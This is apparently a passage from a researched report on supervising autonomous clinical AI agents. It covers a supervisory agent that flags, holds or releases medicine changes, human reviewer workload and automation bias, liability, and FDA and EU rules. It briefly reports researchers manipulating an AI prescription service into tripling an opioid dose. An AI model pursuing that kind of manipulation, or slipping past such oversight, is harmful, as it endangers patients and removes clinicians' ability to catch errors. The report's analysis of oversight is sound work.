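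| Overseeing the whole system | The usual rates of flags, errors and delays, and the ways both agents fail | Several hours a week, away from individual cases | Narrow permissions, order a retest or stop the clinical agent |

Every clinic needs somebody to oversee the whole system, even if clinicians approve every action. A reviewer who reads one case at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across many cases.

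The overseer can review a sample of the agents' outputs. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes for invented statements, accidental inclusions, omissions and bias, then rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. A clinic could grade a sample of released medicine changes in the same way.

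### The argument over routine approval

ARPA-H's reason for moving past routine approval is the shortage of clinicians. In its call for proposals, it argues that more autonomous agents are more likely to make a large difference as the shortage worsens. According to TechTarget, the United States is expected to have too few cardiologists as demand for heart care grows, and programme manager Haider Warraich describes the agent as a "clinician-extender" that provides some care itself and calls in the clinical team when necessary.

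If each review takes five minutes, the invented clinic would need 83 hours a week to approve 1,000 medicine changes, which is full-time work for two clinicians. A county without a cardiologist may not have them. If approval is compulsory there, patients may stay on starting doses.

Physician groups argue that physicians should remain central to developing, deploying and overseeing health-care AI, TechTarget reports. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* (Miura, Takahashi and Kubota, 2026) calls for a rule that AI can never place an order and that an authorised prescriber reviews every medicine change, which is stricter than most ADVOCATE teams could accept.

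Kantor doubts that a person can supervise an agent just by being in the loop. Agents work faster than people and run around the clock, while medicine's existing safeguards developed to deal with human errors at a human pace. This mismatch is a reason to worry about removing clinician approval, but also to doubt that approval works, since the clinician may see only the final order.

Routine approval also lets the clinic learn how often its clinical agent is wrong, when clinicians read every proposal. If they stop, the clinic has to pay for audits to get that information.

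### What reviewers would catch at the invented clinic

The clinic's earlier calculations allowed ten minutes for a review. Suppose a well-designed screen gathers the evidence and cuts this to five minutes, and that reviewers catch 80% of the serious errors they see.

| | Approve all 1,000 changes | Review the 124 flagged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time per week | 83 hours | Just over 10 hours |
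| Serious errors that reviewers see | 30 | 27 |
| Serious errors that reviewers miss | 6 | 5.4 |
| Serious errors released without review | 0 | 3 |
| Serious errors that reach patients | 6 | 8.4 |

Full review catches two or three more errors a week than flagged review, but it takes eight times as long. Adding the weekly audit of 50 released changes, which takes about eight hours, brings the total for flagged review to about 19 hours a week.

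The comparison changes if reviewers pay less attention when they have more to read. A clinician who reviews every case sees a serious error in about one in 33, while a clinician who reviews only flagged changes sees one in more than a fifth of them. If reviewers caught only 60% of the errors across all 1,000 cases, 12 would reach patients each week, and flagged review would be safer as well as quicker.

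Flagged review catches 72% of errors, because the supervisory agent flags 90% of them and reviewers catch 80% of those flagged. Full review is safer only if reviewers catch more than 72% of all errors over a whole week of cases. Nobody can know whether a clinic's reviewers exceed that rate without measuring their attention.

Reviewers also reject sound changes. If they rejected 5% of the sound changes they saw, reviewing every change would block about 49 of them a week, while reviewing only flagged changes would block about five.

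### When there is time for only 60 flags

Suppose the clinic's staff have five hours a week for reviews, enough for 60 flags. Unless somebody decides what to do with the other 64 each week, more than 250 flagged changes will be waiting after four weeks.

| Response | Serious errors reaching patients each week | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hire someone for another 5.3 hours a week | 8.4 | Higher staff costs |
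| Cut the agent's proposals to 484 a week | 4.1 | 516 changes a week need another route or don't happen |
| Release the 64 flagged changes with the lowest estimated risk | 12.4 | None that anyone would notice quickly |
| Read all 124 in the same five hours | 16.5, if reviewers catch only half the errors | Tired staff |

The third row assumes that the 60 riskiest flags contain 22 of the 27 flagged errors. The remaining 64 flags would then contain five errors, or about one in 13 flags. That is far above the clinic's 1% risk ceiling for unreviewed medicine changes, which already rules this option out.

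In this example, having reviewers read faster is the most dangerous response. It would be worse than releasing the 64 changes unread if reviewers then caught less than about 65% of errors. It is also the most tempting response, because it needs no meeting or budget.

Delegating less can also create problems. Requiring approval for the 516 changes would give the clinic's clinicians 43 more hours of reviewing. To reduce the work, the clinic has to give the agent fewer patients or fewer kinds of task, and arrange ordinary care for the rest. If it can neither do that nor hire more staff, it can't yet run the agent at this size.

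### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The 80% figure is invented, and experiments suggest it could be optimistic. People tend to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

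Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the reduction in those cases was about 28 points.

The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A clinic's reviewers are less free to ignore the AI's proposal, because they have to review it.

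The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from not receiving good advice in three cases and the rest from bad advice. The scores also don't directly measure the share of errors caught. Still, the result weighs against relying on training alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a larger trial of whether warnings help. In it, 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

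The coloured light resembles a supervisory agent's flag, so this is modest evidence that flags can improve human judgement. The physicians saw both cues together, so their effects cannot be separated. A light can also give false reassurance if the models behind it lack an important test result.

### Alerts that clinicians stop reading

Hospitals have used a simpler kind of flag for decades. When a doctor orders a medicine, the EHR may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them.

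Many overrides were reasonable because many warnings were useless. Across the studies, reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Kidney-related warnings, which matter most for heart-failure medicines, had some of the worst results. Clinicians overrode at least 74% of them, and the share of those overrides judged appropriate ranged from 12% in one study to 87.5% in another. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

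Reducing the number of unimportant warnings helps, but clinicians still override some warnings they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The study also reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

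Warnings that are too frequent cause alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, so that they dismiss true ones too. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75%.

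At the invented clinic, 78% of flags are false alarms. That is better than 92%, but reviewers will still spend most of their time finding nothing wrong. Holding an order has an advantage over a pop-up warning because the order can't go ahead until somebody acts. Poly and colleagues mention evidence that such hard stops reduce inappropriate overrides, but advise using them sparingly. Hard stops can also fail if reviewers press "release" out of habit.

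The most common reasons for overriding an alert were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the medicine before. The clinic can ensure that the promised monitoring happens. For example, if a reviewer releases a spironolactone increase with the reason "will monitor", the software should require a date for the blood test and book it.

### Google's trial of review after the conversation

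In the trials with planted errors, physicians worked on written cases with advice from a chatbot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to a working clinic. Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed-AMIE) interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. A second agent checks each message before the patient sees it and removes any advice it finds. The system then writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician later reviews both and decides whether to send the message.

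Patient actors played 60 scenarios. For comparison with the AI, early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restriction. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the work without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians judged the results.

The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a clinic that now spends 100 hours a week on such consultations would save about 40 hours, which is useful but far less than ARPA-H hopes to save.

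The independent physicians rated the overall result poor or worse in 20% of scenarios with g-AMIE, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 25% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, which gave the AI an advantage. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge how these professionals perform in practice.

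The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. In 26 scenarios, the independent physicians thought that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. Yet the reviewers had often considered their changes clinically important, and they consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had made up.

Some edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes or adapted them for billing, the judges may have had different priorities, and physicians often disagree anyway. These factors could explain the result without any fault in the reviewing. But the trial doesn't support the idea that review by an experienced doctor is enough to make a draft safer.

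Human review can work very well on other tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician correcting a note of their own consultation remembers what the patient said, but someone reviewing a dose increase may never have met the patient and has to rely on the record.

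The same review warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note, so five minutes for a medicine change is plausible.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Clinicians can check an agent's work partly because they learned to do that work themselves. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight" because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread, while their successors may supervise tasks they never learned to perform. Kantor presents this loss of ability, called deskilling, as a risk but does not measure how much skill clinicians lose or how quickly.

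At the invented clinic, a junior clinician learns to recognise a harmless rise in creatinine by adjusting medicines for many ordinary patients. If the agent treats those patients, the clinician mostly sees flagged cases and may come to think every small rise is dangerous.

The clinic can keep some patients under fully human care and divide them among the reviewers. Twice a year, it can ask reviewers to plan treatment for a set of cases without either agent's help, and compare their answers with earlier ones. This takes time that the agent was supposed to save. But the clinic needs people who can adjust medicines unaided anyway, because they have to take over hundreds of patients whenever the agent stops.

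### What the review screen should show

Vedadi and colleagues designed their review screen with ten physicians. It shows the full conversation on the left, the structured note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Reviewers can edit the note and the message, and check any statement against the conversation.

Even so, they found the work tiring. The g-AMIE notes were longer than the human ones and took slightly longer to review, and reviewers often deleted the system's justification for its diagnosis. A medicine review needs a shorter display, with the supporting documents one click away. For the second patient's spironolactone increase, it might contain:

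| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Spironolactone, from 25 mg to 50 mg once a day |
| Reason for the flag | Newer potassium result found |
| Key results | Potassium 5.8 on 11 May (outside laboratory); 4.6 on 14 April (clinic) |
| Not checked | Pharmacy records; whether the patient uses a salt substitute |
| Current treatment | Patient still taking 25 mg a day |
| Choices | Release, change, reject, ask for more information, call the patient |

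Reviewers notice missing information less easily than a wrong number, so the screen has to point it out in the "not checked" row. It also shows the current treatment as a reminder that rejecting the increase leaves that treatment unchanged.

For the riskiest changes, the clinic could show the reviewer the patient's results and ask for a decision before revealing the agent's proposal. Miura and colleagues argue that fluent AI drafts lead clinicians to check a judgement instead of forming their own. Asking for the decision first might prevent this, but it would take longer, and the clinic should test whether it catches more errors.

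ARPA-H requires that, by the end of Phase 1B, clinicians give the supervisory agent's app a user acceptance score above 90 out of 100 and that its summaries for the clinical team score above 95 for quality. Reviewers could still miss half the errors on a screen that met both targets. They may even trust the app too much because it is pleasant to use and its summaries are clear.

### Time and authority

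Miura and colleagues call the work of checking AI output a "verification tax". If nobody plans for it, it falls on whichever clinician seems most responsible, usually on top of a full day of appointments. They recommend giving reviewers protected time with no other duties.

The invented clinic should set aside more review time than the weekly average of ten hours. Its control chart allows for up to 155 flags in a normal week, which would take 13 hours to review, or about two and a half hours a day over five days. The clinic could divide this between two people so that nobody reads flags for a whole morning. It also needs cover for holidays and illness, and a way to review urgent cases before the next session.

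Reviewers need the authority to overrule both agents. They should be able to reject a change that the supervisory agent released, release one that it held, and stop a whole type of change if they see a pattern of problems. The clinic should not count rejections against them or reward them for speed. Requiring reviewers to explain every rejection to a manager, but never a release, would encourage them to release changes they should reject.

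Reviewers also need a way to find out more. The g-AMIE reviewers could either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. Some said in interviews that this was too restrictive, and that they wanted more ways to escalate care and to contact the patient directly. At the invented clinic, a reviewer may learn more from a two-minute call about dizziness or salt substitutes than from another ten minutes with the record.

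### Testing the reviewers

The clinic can measure its reviewers' attention by adding test cases to their queue. Each looks like an ordinary flag but concerns an invented patient, and the gateway blocks any resulting order from reaching the EHR. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are.

Five planted errors a week would add 25 minutes of work. After 12 weeks, the clinic would have 60 results. If reviewers caught 48, the measured rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 80% from 60%, but not from 75%. The clinic could also use the measured rate to replace the guess in the formula for the escalation threshold.

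In the two trials with planted errors, half of the affected physicians' cases contained them, a far higher share than a clinic's reviewers would see. A clinic that requires human approval of every action should therefore spread its test errors thinly across the full 1,000 cases, because otherwise it will measure how reviewers behave when errors are common.

Some tests should present sound treatment changes, to measure how often reviewers reject good treatment. Others should depend on a fact missing from the screen, such as a result the laboratory gives only by telephone, so that the reviewer passes by asking for the missing fact.

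Managers should use the results mainly to improve how review work is organised. If the catch rate falls in the last half-hour of each session, shortening the sessions is a better remedy than warning the reviewers. A reviewer who repeatedly misses dangerous errors needs retraining and should stop reviewing until it is complete.

### Nurses as first reviewers

Miura and colleagues propose that advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, be the first to check much of what AI produces in primary care. They argue that these nurses may notice when a technically correct plan won't work for a particular person, because they already coordinate care, teach patients and follow them over long periods.

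| AI output | First reviewer | When a physician takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and instructions for patients | Nurse | A new diagnosis or treatment is implied, or a medicine question goes beyond a refill |
| Draft notes | Nurse, then physician sign-off | The diagnosis is uncertain or the history conflicts |
| Low-risk triage under a protocol | Nurse | The case falls outside the protocol or has a warning sign |
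| Diagnostic reasoning | Physician, with nurse support | Always |
| Medicine suggestions | Physician or pharmacist, with nurse support | Any medicine is started or changed |
| Orders, prescriptions and referrals | Physician only | Always |

The proposal is a commentary and contains no trial. It also acknowledges that the verification tax could simply move from doctors to nurses if the nurses get no extra time.

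Taken literally, the scheme would forbid the dose increases that the invented clinic delegates. The clinic could adapt the scheme by having a nurse look at all 124 flags and refer the doubtful ones to a physician. If the nurse referred 40, the physician's review time would fall from just over ten hours a week to just over three.

But each extra person who can release a change can also miss an error. If the nurse passes on 90% of the serious errors and the physician catches 80% of those, together they catch 72%, and the number of serious errors reaching patients rises from 8.4 to 10.6 a week.

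The nurse can make up for this by giving the physician better information. If calling the patient or laboratory before the physician looks at the case raises the physician's catch rate from 80% to 90%, the number of errors falls to 8.1. So the clinic should give its nurses time to make those calls, and let them release a flag without a physician only for specific reasons, such as a new blood result that removes the original concern. Where the law and the clinic's protocols allow experienced heart-failure nurses to adjust medicines, those nurses could decide many cases alone, and the second step would be unnecessary.

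### What patients are told and how they reach a person

At the end of each conversation, g-AMIE told the patient that an overseeing physician would receive the transcript, which was true for every patient in the trial. At the invented clinic, clinicians would review only about one medicine change in eight, so a general assurance that "doctors oversee your care" would mislead most patients.

ARPA-H expects a patient's own doctor to prescribe the clinical agent, and the prescribing appointment is a good time to explain it. The doctor should cover which changes the agent can make without a clinician, which changes a person always checks, and which data the agent uses and can't access. The doctor should also explain how to report a medicine from another doctor or a test from an outside laboratory, since the patient may be the only person who knows about it.

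The clinic should ask patients for their agreement and offer ordinary care to those who decline. If ordinary care means a longer wait for dose changes, the doctor should tell them. Vedadi and colleagues describe a cautious precedent in Mo, a medical chat agent from the French company Alan. Patients choose whether to use it, the company excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

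Each message about a medicine should state who made the decision, because people forget an explanation given only once at the start. A message might read, "The clinic's AI system has raised your bisoprolol dose. No clinician has reviewed this change. To speak to a nurse before you take the new dose, call this number." Some patients will call, and a few will refuse the change. The clinic should treat those calls as part of the safety system, because a patient who mentions a fainting spell may reveal an error that both agents missed.

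The number patients call to ask for a person must connect them to someone who can see the record and pause the change. The clinical agent should not answer the call, try to resolve the problem first or decide whether the request is justified. If 20 patients a week asked for a person and each call took ten minutes, the clinic would need a little over three hours of staff time a week, in addition to the time for its reviews. The clinic should also provide interpreters and a route for people who can't use an app.

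Staff can test the arrangement by making calls, including at night and on weekends, and recording how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. If callers usually get a recorded message or a promise to call back in three days, the clinic shouldn't tell patients they can speak to a person whenever they want.

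## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

When an AI system recommends a prescription that harms a patient, responsibility could fall on the physician, the company that owns the system or the people who built it. The American Medical Association, the largest professional body for US doctors, raises this question in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*. If a hospital uses both a clinical agent and a supervisory agent, more parties could be responsible.

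### One injury and five parties

Suppose the second patient's case goes wrong. The outside laboratory sends the potassium result of 5.8 electronically but misspells the patient's name. The EHR can't match the result to a patient and puts it in a queue that neither agent can search. The clinical agent uses the 28-day-old result of 4.6 and proposes 50 mg of spironolactone. The supervisory agent detects that the result is old and estimates a 2% chance of a serious error.

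The hospital that owns the clinic recently raised the escalation threshold from 1% to 3% because two clinicians had left. It has also set no limit on the age of blood results. The supervisory agent releases the order, and no clinician sees it. Six days later, the patient's heart stops. Paramedics restart it, but the patient has lasting brain damage.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What courts haven't settled |
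|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent's developer | How the agent finds and dates test results | In tests, the agent sometimes relied on old results | Whether the agent counts as a product |
| Supervisory agent's developer | The risk estimate and the range of thresholds on offer | It had tested only a 1% threshold but let customers choose up to 5% | Whether it owes patients a duty when another company's agent proposes the harmful action |
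| Hospital | The threshold, the staffing and the list of delegated actions | Its own forecast showed 166 more serious errors a year | How a reasonable hospital supervises such agents |
| Prescribing clinician | Whether this patient used the agent | The agent could raise doses, but nobody had mentioned the new threshold | How far a clinician answers for the agent's later actions |
| Record vendor | What happens to unmatched results | Other hospitals had complained about the queue | Whether it owes patients a duty when software, not a clinician, reads the record |

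American courts have not yet ruled on an injury caused by a clinical AI agent and the supervisory agent that controls it. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases about hospitals, drugs, devices and software, and the answers would vary by state.

### Negligence and the hospital's own duty

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a party owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. The hospital looks the most exposed to liability of the five parties. It is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but the law doesn't treat software as an employee, and no clinician handled the order. The patient could still claim that the managers who raised the threshold were negligent, or that the hospital failed in its own duty to run a safe system. Many states recognise such a duty, and the leading case is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Darling v. Charleston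 Community Memorial Hospital* (1965).

The clinic's formula for escalation closely resembles a well-known test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the precaution is a clinician's review, and the expected loss it prevents is the 2% risk of error multiplied by the 80% of errors that reviewers catch and by the average loss per error.

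| Assumptions | Cost of review and delay | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to skip the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's original values | $32 | $64 | Yes |
| Managers' higher price for clinicians' time | $96 | $64 | No |
| The same higher price, with an average loss of $8,000 | $96 | $128 | Yes |

The answer depends on two values that the hospital chose, and a court could reject both. Courts also rarely decide cases by calculation. Medical claims usually depend on expert evidence about accepted practice, and there is no accepted practice yet for supervisory agents.

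The hospital's forecast would be damaging evidence, because the hospital went ahead despite expecting 166 more missed errors a year. If one in 50 injures a patient, that means about three more injured patients a year. A California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford in 1981, partly on evidence that the company had weighed the cost of a safer fuel system against the injuries it would prevent. A hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody made such forecasts, but without one the hospital couldn't show that it had considered patients' safety and would be less likely to notice that the change was a bad idea.

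To prove causation, the patient must usually show that a review would more likely than not have prevented the injury. This is easy if the hospital's reviewers catch 80% of serious errors. It is harder if they are overworked and catch 40%, because the hospital can use its poor reviewing as a defence and argue that a reviewer would probably have missed this error too. Some states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

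The prescribing clinician has a much stronger defence. They chose the agent for this patient four months earlier, on the understanding that a 1% threshold applied, and had no chance to stop the order. Their defence would be weaker if they had known that the patient often used outside laboratories whose results went missing, or had ignored a message about the new threshold.

### Product liability

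In most US states, the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless, although claims about design and warnings often depend on what was reasonable. The patient would argue that the clinical agent should have refused to increase the dose of a potassium-raising drug based on a month-old result. The claim is fairly strong because that rule is obvious and easy to implement.

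The supervisory agent's developer would reply that its product worked, because the agent estimated a 2% risk and the hospital chose to accept it. But the developer offered thresholds up to 5% without testing those above 1%, and it could foresee that a short-staffed hospital would choose one. It could have blocked the untested thresholds or warned customers that it had no evidence for them.

Developers must also act on what they learn after release. In March 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion piece by an emergency physician who works for an AI company. Once a developer knows of such a weakness, the longer it goes without fixing it or issuing a warning, the stronger the claim of a patient who is later harmed.

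Several parts of product liability law are unsettled for AI. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which falls outside product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go forward, but that early ruling did not decide liability. Drug and device makers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, but it is unclear how this rule would work when no doctor sees the dose change.

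The developer's choice of FDA review route could also affect whether injured patients can sue it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims about the safety of a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims about devices that had gone through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. It has not ruled on the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

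The record vendor's contract may limit what the hospital can recover from it, but may not limit the patient's claim, because the patient never signed it. Contracts between the hospital and its suppliers mostly determine how they divide the cost of a claim afterwards. If a jury awards $5 million and assigns 40% of the fault to a start-up that has since closed, the patient loses $2 million in states where each party pays only its own share. A hospital should require its suppliers to carry enough insurance for a serious injury, and to keep it after the contract ends.

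### The FDA route for the clinical agent

The FDA's position on clinical agents is still developing. When ADVOCATE opened in January 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the agency had authorised predictive AI but not yet generative AI, which produces new text or plans. Haider Warraich said the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. A device needs an intended use, such as adjusting certain medicines for a defined group of patients, so that the FDA can judge whether the evidence supports that use.

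In ARPA-H's award announcement, Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, called patient-facing agents a frontier and said that developers, clinicians and the agency would need to work closely together to get the regulatory framework right. ARPA-H expects ADVOCATE to help develop that framework. The teams are therefore building products before the FDA has finished writing the rules for them. The AMA has separately called for the FDA to base its oversight of generative AI on risk.

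According to the Los Angeles Times piece, guidance that the FDA updated in January leaves software outside device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction before she signs a prescription would be exempt, but a clinical agent that changes the prescription on its own would not, because no physician reviews its reasons first. Adding an approval button probably wouldn't preserve the exemption if clinicians had no time to read the reasons before pressing it.

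Under ARPA-H's original call, the clinical-agent teams first ask the FDA how it would classify their products. To test an unauthorised device on patients, they may then need an investigational device exemption, which is permission to use it in a study.

The teams' 24-month deadline for applying to the FDA falls before the randomised trials start, so the first applications will rest largely on laboratory tests, simulated patients and any smaller studies the teams have finished. The FDA could authorise an agent on that evidence and require more data later, or wait for the trial results. Anyone offered an "FDA-authorised" clinical agent in 2029 should ask whether the FDA had those results when it authorised the agent.

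Authorisation is also separate from payment, so a product could have a billing code and still need FDA clearance before anyone may lawfully use it. The National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal that would let hospitals bill for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician.

### Does the supervisor fit the MDDT category?

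ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisory agent as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT). An MDDT is a method, material or measurement that helps assess whether a medical device is safe, effective or performing well. Examples include symptom questionnaires, laboratory models and tests for biological markers. Once the FDA qualifies a tool for a stated "context of use", developers can rely on it in that context without proving its value again in each application.

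Qualification does not permit anyone to sell the tool for treating patients. In 2024, the FDA qualified Apple's atrial fibrillation history feature to estimate how much time patients spend in an abnormal rhythm in studies of heart-rhythm treatments. Apple already had separate clearance to offer the feature to patients.

Part of the supervisory agent's job fits this category well. The agent is measuring a device if it estimates how often a clinical agent gives unsafe advice, detects drift and sends the results to the FDA. A qualified tool could give regulators comparable data on clinical agents from many companies, which is one of ARPA-H's main aims.

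ARPA-H also requires the supervisory agent to exert "direct live control" over the clinical agent, and this part fits badly. If the supervisory agent holds a spironolactone reduction, the patient stays on the higher dose, and if it releases an increase, the patient gets more of the drug without a clinician's approval. The software therefore decides which treatment goes ahead, and under US law, software intended for treating or preventing disease is generally a device.

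The hospital removes the clinician's approval because the supervisory agent is there, so a patient is worse off than under the old arrangement if the agent misses an error that a clinician would have caught. A supporter could answer that the agent never proposes treatment and only makes a risky product safer, but this leaves out the loss of the clinician's check. In the injury described above, the agent's release was the last step before the order reached the EHR.

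The FDA could review the two agents together as one system. That would test the combination patients receive, but each new pairing could need another application, which defeats the purpose of a supervisor that works with many agents. Automated insulin delivery may be a better model. In 2018 and 2019, the FDA created separate device categories for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and dosing software that can work with compatible parts from other makers. Each part must meet set requirements for accuracy, communication and safe failure.

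Insulin software shows that the FDA can authorise parts of a system separately and still regulate the ones that control treatment. The comparison is limited, because insulin software adjusts one drug using a glucose reading every few minutes, while a supervisory agent may read years of notes about any disease. Even so, the supervisory agent's measurements could qualify as an MDDT, while its power to release, hold and stop orders could go through device authorisation. If ARPA-H obtains only MDDT qualification, a hospital should ask the FDA in writing whether the qualification covers live control before switching the agent on.

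### Updates and settings after authorisation

Both agents will change after the FDA first reviews them. A developer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test each one, and what could go wrong. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

Such a plan could cover control settings. The developer might show that the agents are safe with any threshold from 0.5% to 1%, and let hospitals choose within that range. The invented hospital's 3% would fall outside it. The plan must also be specific, so it is unlikely to cover an agent that keeps learning from clinicians' feedback in ways nobody can describe in advance. Applying the feedback in tested batches would fit the rules much better.

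US doctors are often allowed to use a device in ways the FDA hasn't authorised. A patient's lawyer would still ask why the hospital chose a setting that nobody had tested. A hospital that alters a device enough may also take on some of a manufacturer's duties.

### European duties

A European hospital that bought the agents would face different rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that guides treatment generally needs an independent conformity assessment. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a device of this kind or a safety component of one. The supervisory agent's purpose is safety, so it probably fits European law more clearly than it fits the MDDT category.

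| Duty under the AI Act | What it involves | In the invented injury |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The developer designs the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override it and stop it | Nobody had to approve each dose, but somebody needed a real chance to notice and intervene |
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and the developer and hospital keep the logs they control for at least six months | The log shows the potassium result's age, the 2% estimate and the 3% threshold |
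| Use by the hospital | The hospital follows the instructions, gives oversight to trained people with authority, checks the input data it controls and reports serious incidents | The hospital used an untested threshold and left results in an unsearched queue |

Six months is too short for a clinic, because an injury may be discovered much later and patients often have years to sue.

The Act also gives the developer's duties to any organisation that substantially changes a high-risk system in a way the original assessment didn't foresee. Raising the threshold to 3% could count as such a change if the assessment covered only 1%. The hospital might then have to show that the altered system meets the Act's requirements, which few hospitals could do.

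An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier one applies to uses that the Act lists, including emergency patient triage, so an agent that sorts reports of new breathlessness might have to comply sooner. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital should check the status of that proposal before planning around either date.

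Other European laws apply regardless of when the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which very likely include a dose increase without a clinician's approval. For such decisions based on health data, it usually requires explicit consent, and the patient can ask for a human to intervene. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases, such as when a company refuses to disclose evidence. The injured patient in the invented example would probably have an easier claim against the developers in Europe than in most US states.

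### State laws on prescribing and licences

Even an FDA-authorised agent may not be allowed to prescribe. Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed under state law, and states issue those licences to people. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA authorised it. Utah's pilot proceeded because the state waived its own rules.

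A clinic might argue that a physician has signed a protocol and the agent merely follows it. Many states let nurses and pharmacists adjust medicines under such protocols, but those laws generally name licensed professionals. Whether software can take their place is untested, so the clinic needs a written answer from its state medical and pharmacy boards.

| State | Law or proposal | Effect on delegation |
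|---|---|---|
| New York | A bill introduced in 2026 compares clinical AI to a doctor practising without a licence | Could make even basic medical guidance from AI illegal |
| California | Patients must be told when generative AI produces a message about their care, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed it | Delegated dose changes need a notice and a way to reach a person |
| Texas | A 2025 law on health records requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records it creates | Could defeat the purpose of delegation if a clinician must read every record |
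| Texas | Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars insurers from using AI to make decisions against coverage, even in part | None on treatment, but an agent couldn't refuse payment for it |

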